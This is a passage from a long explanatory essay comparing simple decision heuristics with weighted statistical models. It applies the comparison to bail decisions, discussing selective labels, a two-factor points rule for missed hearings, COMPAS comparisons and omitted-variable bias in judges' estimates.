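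Take-the-best can agree with a weighted sum and still be wrong about new cases, because the order of the cues also comes from past data. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's simulations, the cues met the condition perfectly and take-the-best had no statistical bias, but it was less accurate than a more elaborate method of ordering the cues, which had less variance in that environment.

### Redundant cues, few cases and an uncertain future

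A second cue is also of little use if it mostly repeats the first. In the trademark opinions, findings on sales outlets usually matched those on the proximity of the goods, so a judge who had assessed one would learn little from the other. Overlap makes weights hard to estimate, because few past cases show each cue's separate effect. Wang and colleagues report that take-the-best generally does better relative to other models as cues become more redundant.

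Counting cues works better when many imperfect cues each add something new, because the errors of some can be offset by others. Take-the-best loses this benefit because it stops at the first cue that separates the options. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a proof that if every possible imperfect cue were available, counting them would get every comparison right.

The more accurate method on the same problem can change with the number of past cases available to learn from. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, used ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms, to predict which of two houses sold for more. After learning from 20 comparisons, take-the-best predicted new ones better than multiple regression, the standard method for estimating weights, but after 100, regression was better.

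When outcomes depend heavily on chance, each case reveals less about the true pattern, which has much the same effect as having too few cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of experienced retail managers, who assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months is gone. This rule predicted inactive customers better than a sophisticated statistical model. Their investment example is the rule of dividing money equally among the available funds, which needs no past data. None of the 14 optimizing methods it was compared with consistently earned better returns, though each had learned from ten years of prices.

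But the future can also be uncertain because the world changes, and the evidence for simple rules is weaker in that case. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) points out that equal weights can predict better than estimated weights when the estimation errors exceed the real differences between the weights, but that this doesn't show that simple models do better in environments nobody has seen. Suppose a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings. Forgetful defendants might start turning up, and an earlier missed hearing would then predict less than it used to. A rule that relied on that cue alone could lose more accuracy than one that used several.

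### Twenty tests on real data

In the best-known comparison, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the methods on 20 real problems in 1999. The problems included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school dropout rates, and each had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers fitted each method to half of the objects, then used it to predict which of two objects in the other half had the higher value.

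One problem was to say which of two American cities had more homeless people per million residents. The most valid cue was whether the city had rent control. Los Angeles did and Chicago didn't, so take-the-best correctly picks Los Angeles. It also picks New York over Chicago, which is wrong. Counting all six warning signs gives the same wrong answer, because New York has five and Chicago has four.

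| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying (counting cues, with equal weights) | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Regression fitted its training data best but predicted new data least accurately. The differences in predictive accuracy were small, so the more striking result is how little accuracy the take-the-best heuristic lost by ignoring more than two-thirds of the cues.

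However, Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on each other, did up to three percentage points better than take-the-best on average across the same problems, though it needed days of computing time. The researchers had also reduced numerical cues, such as a city's unemployment rate, to "above" or "below" the median, which discarded detail that regression could have used. But Wang and colleagues describe a later version of take-the-best that uses the original numbers and did very well against more complex models in 39 real environments, so take-the-best's success doesn't seem to depend on simplifying the cues.

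Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against neural networks and other flexible methods on the populations of German cities. The flexible methods were more accurate than take-the-best once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities. But Henry Brighton noticed that the test included the cities used for learning, which favors methods that memorize. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was more accurate at every sample size.

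### Models that outperform the person they copy

Tallying uses every cue but ignores differences in their importance. Much of the evidence for it comes from Robyn Dawes, whose work inspired Levy's argument about factor overload. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions with those of several kinds of weighted sum. The figures below are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

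| What people predicted | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

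To model a person, a researcher finds the weights that best reproduce that person's own judgments, then uses the weighted sum in the person's place. The model has no information that the person lacked, yet it predicted better in all four tasks. In the first task, 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists were less accurate than their own models. The usual explanation is that a person may judge the same file differently on different days, while the model applies that person's typical weights every time.

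Random weights did about as well as the models of people's judgments or better, provided that each cue counted in the right direction, and equal weights did better still. The models' accuracy therefore owed little to capturing the particular weights people gave the cues and removing the noise. It depended mainly on knowing which cues to use and which way each one pointed.

Estimating the weights is worthwhile only with enough data, which Dawes puts at 15 to 20 cases for each cue. His results roughly fit that rule. Regression clearly beat equal weights for the 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 test scores, but lost on the grades of 90 students, with ten cues. By his estimate, estimating weights for the nine factors in the old rule 3.9 would take 135 to 180 past applications with known right answers.

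Dawes found one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. When another researcher rescaled some of the financial figures, most of the models beat the officers. The simplest rule, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, was right 80% of the time.

These results support part of Levy's argument. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of the details they had recorded did. If judges also have difficulty combining details, counting the factors, which the Court of Appeal discouraged, may be better than forming an overall impression.

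There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to courts. Dawes compared people with models that used the same recorded information, but magistrates also see things that nobody records, such as how violent an assault was. And a model of a magistrate's decisions removes only their inconsistency, so it would repeat any systematic bias in them.

### Discarding information or giving it less weight

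Parpart and colleagues argue that ignoring information is almost never the best policy, even when it beats regression. Their argument starts from a method called ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize this sum:

squared error on past cases + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression, which fits the weights to the past cases alone. A larger θ penalizes large weights, which makes the result depend less on chance patterns in the data. Parpart and colleagues used a version that fixes in advance which way each cue points. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero and become more alike. Only their relative sizes affect which option wins, so at the extreme the method is the same as tallying. A second model penalizes the use of information about how the cues overlap, and at its extreme it can be the same as take-the-best.

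Simple rules and regression are therefore two ends of a scale, with intermediate methods between them. When Parpart and colleagues tested points along this scale on the 20 datasets from the 1999 comparison, some intermediate point was best in every one, whether the method had learned from few cases or many. The past cases held useful information about how much each cue mattered, but not enough to justify taking the estimates at face value, as regression does. Tallying ignores that information by treating strong and weak cues alike.

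They also found that when the direction of each cue was fixed in advance, even the regression end of the scale did better than tallying. Part of tallying's usual advantage had come from regression assigning some cues the wrong direction. Legal tests often make the direction clear without any data. For example, an earlier missed hearing counts against release. Simple rules may therefore have less of an advantage in court than in the original comparisons.

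The objection applies most strongly to a statistical tool, which can easily calculate intermediate weights, although someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually with further data. A magistrate with a few minutes for each case can't do any of this by hand, and Parpart and colleagues accept that the brain may use heuristics as an efficient substitute for a better method it can't carry out. So their result doesn't show that a magistrate who tried to weigh everything would do better than one who used a simple rule.

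Later work has tried to combine the two approaches. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) uses tallying or take-the-best as a starting point for ridge regression. The penalty pulls the weights towards the heuristic's answer instead of towards zero, and the data can move them away from it. Applied to bail, this would mean starting with a simple rule and departing from it only as far as the records justified.

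*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when a decision maker is unsure how far to trust the cues, the best policy can be to check them in order of validity and stop once the next one offers too little information. This result depends on a penalty for using cues of doubtful reliability. Without that penalty, there is no reason to discard a useful cue, and Parpart and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

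### Do people use these rules?

The tests on real data don't show whether people actually use such rules, which Kahneman doubted. In experiments by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, people had to pay for each cue, and many bought more information than take-the-best needs. Gigerenzer and Brighton have claimed that most people do rely on fast-and-frugal heuristics. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes this, although the data it reanalyses concern a different heuristic, choosing the option one recognizes.

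Much seems to depend on the situation. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, people played bank consultants who had to say which of two companies was more creditworthy. At first, only about 30% of their choices fitted take-the-best. Then they began to learn whether each answer was right, though nobody told them which method to use. Choices came to fit take-the-best more often in a group where it was right about 90% of the time, and less often in a group where weighing all the cues was right about 90% of the time.

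Time pressure had a similar effect in another experiment. When people had 20 seconds instead of 50 to pick the most profitable of four companies, their choices fitted a version of take-the-best more closely. Magistrates in busy courts also have little time, which may help explain why so few cues predicted their decisions.

### What a court would need

Nearly all this evidence comes from choosing between two options, while a court usually makes a yes-or-no decision about one person. Fast-and-frugal trees suit such decisions, but Wang and colleagues say that researchers understand much less about when these trees are accurate. There are promising examples, including a three-question tree for deciding which emergency patients to send to a coronary care unit. It predicted heart attacks better than the doctors or a standard statistical model did.

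The result also requires an outcome that a simple rule can get right. Bail decisions have one, at least for the defendants a court releases, but cases like *Fred Perry* don't.

Even when there is a clear outcome, someone has to learn which cues predict it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that trusting an expert's intuition requires an environment with valid cues and an expert who has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Their agreement is notable because Klein had spent much of his career studying successful experts such as firefighters, while Kahneman had mostly studied people's errors. They trust an experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse more than a trader's feeling about a stock, because the building probably gives warning signs and the stock probably doesn't.

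Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. They think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others, so a judge could be very good at spotting a weak legal argument and still be bad at predicting who will abscond.

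Bail may well meet the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but it fails the second because the English magistrates lack feedback. Telling them the outcomes would help, but selective labels would still be a problem, because a magistrate who detains everyone without a fixed address will never see one of them come back to court and so won't discover that the rule is too strict.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. Dawes describes a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets a bad tip.

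Judges also cannot rely on feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. The magistrates in Dhami's experiments were highly confident, but this is therefore little evidence that they were right.

Judges don't have to learn the order of the cues from their own experience. Researchers can work it out from court records and give judges a short rule, as Jongbin Jung and colleagues did for bail. Without good records, a judge might do better with a more cautious rule that stops only when two cues point the same way. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this works well when cues are easy to check and the decision maker knows little about how valid they are. The rule would be less useful in a court where the two cues were the police decision and the prosecutor's request, since the prosecutor may have followed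 the police.

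## Simple rules tested against what released defendants did

Court records show which released defendants returned to court, so researchers can fit a simple rule to those outcomes and compare its decisions with the judges' decisions. They first have to account for the defendants whom the judges never released, because there is no record of whether those defendants would have returned.

### The missing part of the record

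Suppose a court has decided 100 cases, and a researcher wants to know whether defendants without a fixed address are riskier to release than the others.

| Defendants | Released | Released and missed a hearing | Detained | Would have missed a hearing if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed address | 60 | 6 | 10 | Unknown |
| No fixed address | 10 | 1 | 20 | Unknown |

Among the released defendants, 10% of those with an address and 10% of those without one missed a hearing. The address could still matter, because the judge released only 10 of the 30 defendants without one, perhaps those whose relatives came to court and promised to bring them back. The true rate for all 30 could be anywhere from 3% (1 in 30), if all 20 detained defendants would have returned, to 70% (21 in 30), if none would have.

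This is the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome researchers want to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that someone in pretrial detention cannot, by definition, fail to appear. More records from the same judge would therefore still lack this outcome for detained defendants.

Researchers can use differences between judges to fill in some of the missing outcomes for detained defendants. If a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judge's records to learn what happened to some of the people a strict judge would have detained. Suppose the lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss a hearing, while the strict judge releases 60 of 100 and 8 miss one. A researcher can apply a rule to the lenient judge's 80 and count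 the 20 it ranks as riskiest as detained. If only 5 of the remaining 60 missed a hearing, the rule has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. Because this method uses only observed outcomes, it can't test a rule that would release people whom even lenient judges detain.

Imputation makes it possible to test any rule, because it replaces each missing outcome with an estimate based on other defendants with the same recorded characteristics. The estimate will be wrong if the judge acted on something the file leaves out, such as the presence of relatives in court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats these outcomes as indeterminate, rather than as facts that went unrecorded.

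Researchers can also run a sensitivity analysis, in which they suppose that a hidden trait influences both the judge and the defendant, then calculate how far it would move their result. The most cautious option is to assume nothing about how judges chose and accept a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would place an existing algorithm among the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness. With so few assumptions, the range can be as wide as 3% to 70%.

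### A bail rule with two facts

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020, first circulated in 2017), Jung, Concannon and colleagues used imputation and sensitivity analysis to test a very short bail rule. They had 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from 2010 to 2015, obtained from the prosecutor's office of a large American city. In each case, the judge had either released the defendant on a promise to return or set bail. The records contained 64 facts about each case, 49 about the charges and 15 about the defendant.

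Their method for building a rule, which they call "select, regress and round", has three steps:

1. Select a few features, adding one at a time and always choosing the one that most improves the fit to past cases.
2. Fit a weight for each chosen feature by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Their version penalizes large weights, much as ridge regression does.
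3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 3 (or minus 3), then round them all to whole numbers.

For example, fitted weights of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 become 3, 1.75 and 0.75 after rescaling, and then 3, 2 and 1.

The five features that Jung and colleagues selected by computer were age, earlier missed hearings, the type of charge, unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. Unstable housing added 3 points, the same as two missed hearings. They worried that a rule like this could harm poorer defendants, so after consulting experts in the prosecutor's office they kept only age and missed hearings. They fitted the weights to the released defendants in a third of the cases, about 38,000 people.

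| Age | Points | Earlier missed hearings | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

In the version they examine most closely, the court releases anyone who scores below 3.5 and sets bail for everyone else. A 25-year-old who has missed one hearing gets 2 points for age and 2 for the missed hearing. The total is 4, so the court sets bail. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 3 and is released. About 20% of released defendants who scored 3 later missed a hearing.

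The rule is compensatory because it adds up points, so being over 50 can make up for two missed hearings. With the cut-off at 3.5, however, a judge can reach exactly the same decisions without adding anything, by using a fast-and-frugal tree. The judge first releases everyone who has never missed a hearing. Of the rest, the judge releases anyone over 50, sets bail for anyone aged 30 or under, and releases people aged 31 to 50 only if they have missed just one hearing.

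### How the rule compared with the judges

Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a hearing. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would have released 79% without bail and that 13.0% of all defendants would have missed a hearing. About a third fewer defendants would have faced bail.

They describe this as detaining a third fewer people, but 45% of the defendants in their data who had to post bail eventually got out. The share of defendants in jail would therefore fall by less than the ten-percentage-point drop in the share required to post bail. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a randomized trial of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment, warns that a defendant counted as released because they owe no cash bail may still be in custody over another charge or an immigration case. In Houston, Manchanda and colleagues noticed that magistrates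 seem to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities want to hold, expecting those authorities to deal with them.

Jung and colleagues also show how often judges released each kind of defendant. The score under the rule is in brackets.

| Age | No missed hearings | One missed hearing | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 or over | 79% (0) | 52% (2) | 33% (3) |
| 31 to 50 | 85% (1) | 70% (3) | 56% (4) |
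| 21 to 30 | 81% (2) | 61% (4) | 46% (5) |
| 18 to 20 | 77% (3) | 53% (5) | 34% (6) |

The judges clearly took missed hearings into account, since the release rate falls along every row. They differed from the rule on age. They released the oldest defendants about as often as the youngest with the same record, although the fitted weights put those groups 3 points apart. They also released 61% of people in their twenties (or aged 30) who had missed one hearing, but only 33% of people over 50 who had missed at least two, although the rule treats the older group as safer. These are averages, so the older defendants may have differed in other ways that worried the judges.

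Disagreement between judges was only part of the problem. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only about half, so two people with the same risk could easily get different decisions. But when Jung and colleagues looked separately at the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases each, they found a statistical rule for nearly every one that would have released more people with fewer missed hearings.

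Judges still seem to have set bail for a somewhat riskier group, even if they sorted people less well than a rule using two facts could. Of the people who had to post bail and got out, about 20% missed a hearing (9% of everyone who had to post bail), compared with 15% of those released without bail.

Jung and colleagues also gave all 64 facts to a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it did almost exactly as well as the two-fact rule. The gap between simple rules and random forests was larger in their tests on 21 other datasets, which covered problems such as diagnosing heart disease and approving credit cards. Rules with up to five features had an average AUC of 0.87, while random forests using every feature averaged 0.92. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen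 person who doesn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

### How much the missing outcomes matter

Whenever the rule and the judge disagreed, Jung and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened under the rule. They fitted a model to another third of the cases to make these estimates, and used the last third for the comparison. As a check, they repeated the estimate separately for each judge's cases. The estimated rate of missed hearings stayed at around 12% to 14%, even for judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, where most outcomes were observed rather than estimated.

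They then imagined a hidden yes-or-no trait, such as whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. If the trait doubled the odds of release and could also double or halve the odds of missing a hearing, their estimates typically moved by half a percentage point. When they tripled the odds instead, the estimates moved by about one point.

The estimated drop in missed hearings, from 13.3% to 13.0%, is smaller than either of those shifts, so it could easily not be real. The gain in releases is much harder to dismiss. Even if the true figure for missed hearings were a point higher, the court would have released ten more defendants in every hundred, with less than one extra missed hearing. A stronger hidden trait, or several together, could still change that conclusion.

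### Why rounding costs so little

A judge setting bail only needs to know whether a defendant's risk is above or below the cut-off, not the exact risk. If the cut-off is 20% and rounding turns a risk of 60% into 55%, the decision stays the same. Rounding mostly changes decisions about people close to the cut-off, for whom the choice between bail and release makes the least difference.

Jung and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They assume that the scores of people who miss hearings and people who don't form two bell curves with different averages, μ₁ and μ₀, but the same variance, σ². If we pick one person from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of μ₁ − μ₀ and a variance of 2σ². AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

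AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Jung and colleagues treat the effect of dropping features and rounding weights as random noise added to each person's score. If the noise has variance σₑ², the variance of the difference rises to 2σ² + 2σₑ², while the average difference stays the same. That gives:

AUC of simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + γ)), where γ = σₑ²/σ²

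The noise enters the formula through a square root, which reduces its effect. On the 21 datasets, γ averaged 0.22 for rules with up to five features. The table applies the formula to a strong model and a weaker one.

| γ | Full model's AUC is 0.90 | Full model's AUC is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Even when the noise varies as much as the scores do within each group, the weaker model loses only 0.06. But the formula doesn't show that a simple rule will always add so little noise, so Jung and colleagues had to measure how much it added. The formula also assumes the errors are random, so it doesn't cover a rule that is always too harsh on one kind of defendant.

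### New York judges and a much larger model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also found that judges could do much better, but with a model too complex to apply in one's head. The model builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used New York City bail cases and dealt with the missing outcomes for detained defendants partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

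In one simulation, following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" is a broad label here, since the model mainly predicted missed hearings. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the two-fact rule, because Jung and colleagues studied only non-violent cases and counted how often bail was set, not how often defendants were jailed. We therefore can't use them to judge how much the extra complexity helped.

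Both studies evaluate judges by outcomes that the researchers chose, but judges may have other aims. A judge might knowingly detain a defendant who would have attended every hearing, because the defendant has threatened a witness. Jung and colleagues accept that judges in the city they studied may consider public safety or whether the defendant can afford bail, although the law there makes flight risk the only relevant consideration. Manchanda and colleagues found that some Houston magistrates at times granted personal bonds to people with pending felony charges because the pending case would ensure punishment if the person offended again.

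Kleinberg and colleagues tested two of the most likely other aims, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities. Their model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A judge who cared about both would still have gained from better predictions. However, a judge may have had another aim that the researchers didn't measure.

Researchers can look for mistakes without knowing how strict a judge wants to be. Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants and 40% of them miss a hearing, but detains people from another group in which at most 25% would have missed one, according to the records of more lenient judges. No single level of caution explains both decisions, so either the judge has misjudged the risks or there is some other reason to favour the first group.

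Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) returned to the city's courts in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* to test whether judges mispredict missed hearings. In a related paper, quoted in the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that "at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes" about the risk of misconduct. This is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may make them too. The claim is still more cautious than the finding that a statistical rule could beat nearly every judge, and it is harder to dismiss by pointing to a judge's other aims.

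### Two facts against a commercial risk score

Simple rules can predict both missed hearings and new arrests. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, studied COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. They found that a weighted sum of two features predicted new arrests almost as well as COMPAS, which has 137 features.

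According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019), a model that used only age and the total number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS, which was right 65.4% of the time. A seven-feature model was right 66.6% of the time. Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people they recruited online, who were right 62% of the time on average.

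COMPAS wasn't a very demanding benchmark. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting that nobody would be arrested is right 52% of the time. It is also unclear how complicated COMPAS is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, notes that the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works, and that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to an ordinary weighted sum. A two-feature sum may have matched COMPAS partly because COMPAS calculated its scores in much the same way.

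The result for untrained people depended heavily on the experiment's set-up. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, feedback that judges almost never get. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with and without this feedback, and added a rarer outcome to predict, arrest for a violent crime.

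| Outcome to predict | How common | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

For violent crime, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they greatly overestimated the risk. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but that is no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime.

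Lin and colleagues then used other records to test whether more information helps people predict risk. Some participants saw five facts about each person, and others saw those five plus ten more, about things such as employment and drinking. The extra facts barely helped the participants but did help a statistical model rank people by risk. In one dataset, the half of the group that participants with all 15 facts judged riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison. The model's riskiest half included 80%, and a half chosen at random would include about 50%.

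This qualifies the two-feature result, because extra facts can help if something combines them properly. It also fits Dawes's view that people are poor at combining information. It gives less support to Levy's idea of factor overload, since people with 15 facts did about as well as people with five.

### What recent research changes

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, which supports one part of the earlier findings. They suggest that the records may contain too few complex patterns for machine learning to find. Age, criminal history and pending charges contain less information than an image or a recording. Many tools that courts use are already simple. The Public Safety Assessment has nine factors, and its makers seem to have fitted the weights by logistic regression and then rounded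 them, much as Jung and colleagues did.

The review also shows that these predictions are only modestly accurate. One survey of six pretrial tools found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. Given one person who has the outcome and one who doesn't, a tool at the top of that range still ranks the wrong person as riskier about a quarter of the time. Short rules may match long ones in this field because nobody can predict the outcome very well from the available facts.

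Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results on whether algorithms predict better than people. Experiments give people a much simpler task than a judge faces, and studies of real courts have to fill in missing outcomes. Judges can also see things that aren't in the database, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but they may also be swayed by a defendant's manner or their own tiredness. The New York results are strong evidence that many judges could predict better, but they don't settle the question for every court.

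### Why this doesn't vindicate judges' own shortcuts

Three cues were enough to predict most bail decisions in London, and two are enough to predict missed hearings about as well as 64. But the study that tested the two-cue rule found that it did better than the judges, so the accuracy of a simple rule doesn't show that judges who rely on a few cues decide well.

The rule was good because Jung and colleagues chose its weights using the behavior of about 38,000 released defendants. London magistrates had no such information, and the cues that best predicted their decisions were other officials' views. Those cues might be accurate, but the success of a different pair of cues in another country isn't evidence that they are.

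When a simple rule outperforms judges, it doesn't follow that the judges were using a bad simple rule. They may have relied on good cues but applied them inconsistently, or given too much weight to one fact, such as the current charge. Or they may have tried to weigh everything and done it badly. Any of these would make judges less accurate than the rule, but they call for different remedies.

Researchers could also test judges' own rules against defendants' outcomes. They would work out each judge's rule from half of that judge's decisions, as Dhami did, then apply it strictly to defendants whom more lenient judges had released, since those defendants' outcomes are known. If the rule predicted missed hearings nearly as well as a rule fitted to outcomes, the judge would mainly need to follow it more consistently. If it predicted them badly, the judge would need a different rule. Manchanda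 and colleagues have already done the first step for 21 Houston magistrates, and they write that data on outcomes would ideally come next.

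## When a missing or misweighted factor causes systematic error

Judges who rely on a few facts can err by leaving out one that matters or by giving one the wrong weight. Neither mistake always causes systematic bias. In the earlier example of a court with few past cases, ignoring a relevant fact even improved the predictions. An omission leads to repeated errors about the same kind of person only under certain conditions, which are easiest to see in an example with two facts.

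### One missing fact

Suppose a defendant's risk of missing the next hearing is:

risk = 0.10 + 0.30A + 0.20B

In this example, a defendant's risk depends on whether they have missed a hearing before and whether the charge is serious. The risk is 10% if neither is true and 60% if both are. The two facts tend to go together, since 80% of defendants who have missed a hearing face a serious charge, compared with 20% of the rest.

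A judge considers only whether a defendant has missed a hearing before, but knows from long experience how often defendants with and without a missed hearing fail to appear. The rate is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.56 for those who have missed one and 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.14 for those who haven't. The table shows 1,000 defendants, half of whom have missed a hearing.

| Missed a hearing before | Serious charge | Defendants | True risk | Judge's estimate |
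|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 | 60% | 56% |
| yes | no | 100 | 40% | 56% |
| no | yes | 100 | 30% | 14% |
| no | no | 400 | 10% | 14% |

If the judge detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%, all 500 defendants who have missed a hearing go to jail. That is right for the 400 with a serious charge, but the 100 with a minor charge have an actual risk of 40%, so the judge wrongly detains them. The judge also underestimates the risk of people with a serious charge and a clean record, at 14% instead of 30%, but this doesn't change the decision because both figures are below the cut-off.

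If the cut-off is 25%, the judge is now right to detain people with a missed hearing and a minor charge, because their risk is 40%. But the judge wrongly releases all 100 people with a serious charge and a clean record, whose risk is 30%. If the cut-off is 35%, the judge makes no wrong decisions. The same one-cue rule can therefore be too harsh on one group, too lenient on another or correct for everyone, depending on how much risk the court accepts.

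The judge would have trouble noticing the problem. With the 50% cut-off, 90% of the decisions are correct, and the estimates are exactly right on average for each group the judge distinguishes. More experience wouldn't help, because it would only confirm those averages.

Leaving out the charge has distorted the weight the judge gives to an earlier missed hearing. A missed hearing adds 30 percentage points to a defendant's risk, but the judge's estimates for defendants with and without one are 42 points apart. The extra 12 points come from the charge, since 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

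### When leaving something out matters

Subtracting the true risk from the judge's estimate gives the error for each defendant:

error = 0.20 × (s − B)

Here *s* is the share of defendants with the same record of missed hearings who face a serious charge. It is 0.8 for those who have missed a hearing and 0.2 for those who haven't. For someone with a missed hearing and a minor charge, the estimate is too high by 0.20 × (0.8 − 0), or 16 percentage points.

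Omitting a fact causes systematic error only if the fact predicts the outcome and the cues the judge uses don't already carry the same information. If the charge had no effect on risk, the 0.20 in the formula would be zero, and so would every error. If everyone who had missed a hearing faced a serious charge and nobody else did, *s* would always equal B, and the judge would estimate everyone's risk correctly without looking at the charge.

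Ignoring a cue still causes errors for some people unless the cue is completely redundant. Suppose 95% of people who have missed a hearing face a serious charge, instead of 80%. The judge now wrongly detains only 25 of the 500 people, but overestimates the risk for each of them by 19 points instead of 16. A nearly redundant cue is usually safe to ignore if the aim is to get the most cases right, but the remaining errors are larger and fall on the few people who don't fit the usual pattern.

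Finally, an omission does harm only if including the missing fact would change the decision. That happens only when the cut-off lies between the estimated risk and the true risk, so a researcher can't tell whether an omission harms anyone just by finding that the judge ignored a useful predictor.

### The right cues in the wrong order

A judge can also make systematic errors while using all the relevant facts. Suppose another judge considers both missed hearings and the charge but swaps their weights, adding 30 points for a serious charge and 20 for an earlier missed hearing. The court's cut-off is 35%.

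| Missed a hearing before | Serious charge | True risk | Judge's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60% | 60% | Detains, correctly |
| yes | no | 40% | 30% | Releases, wrongly |
| no | yes | 30% | 40% | Detains, wrongly |
| no | no | 10% | 10% | Releases, correctly |

This judge gets 200 of the 1,000 cases wrong. The judge who ignored the charge would have got them all right with the same cut-off, so using more information doesn't help a judge who weights it wrongly.

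One reason for the wrong weights could be that some facts are more vivid than others. A violent charge comes with a victim and injuries, while an earlier missed hearing may be a single line in a printout. If people judge risk partly by what comes easily to mind, as Kahneman and Tversky's idea of availability suggests, judges may give the charge too much weight.

The order of factors matters even more with take-the-best, because a serious charge at the top of the list would settle the comparison before the judge considered a clean record or a stable home.

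### Too much weight on the current charge

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein believes that New York judges make this kind of mistake. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), he named it "current offense bias" and called it a cousin of availability bias. The idea comes from the New York bail study, in which Kleinberg and colleagues' model outperformed the judges. According to a short version of Sunstein's article, published under the same title on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. These are the two errors in the last table.

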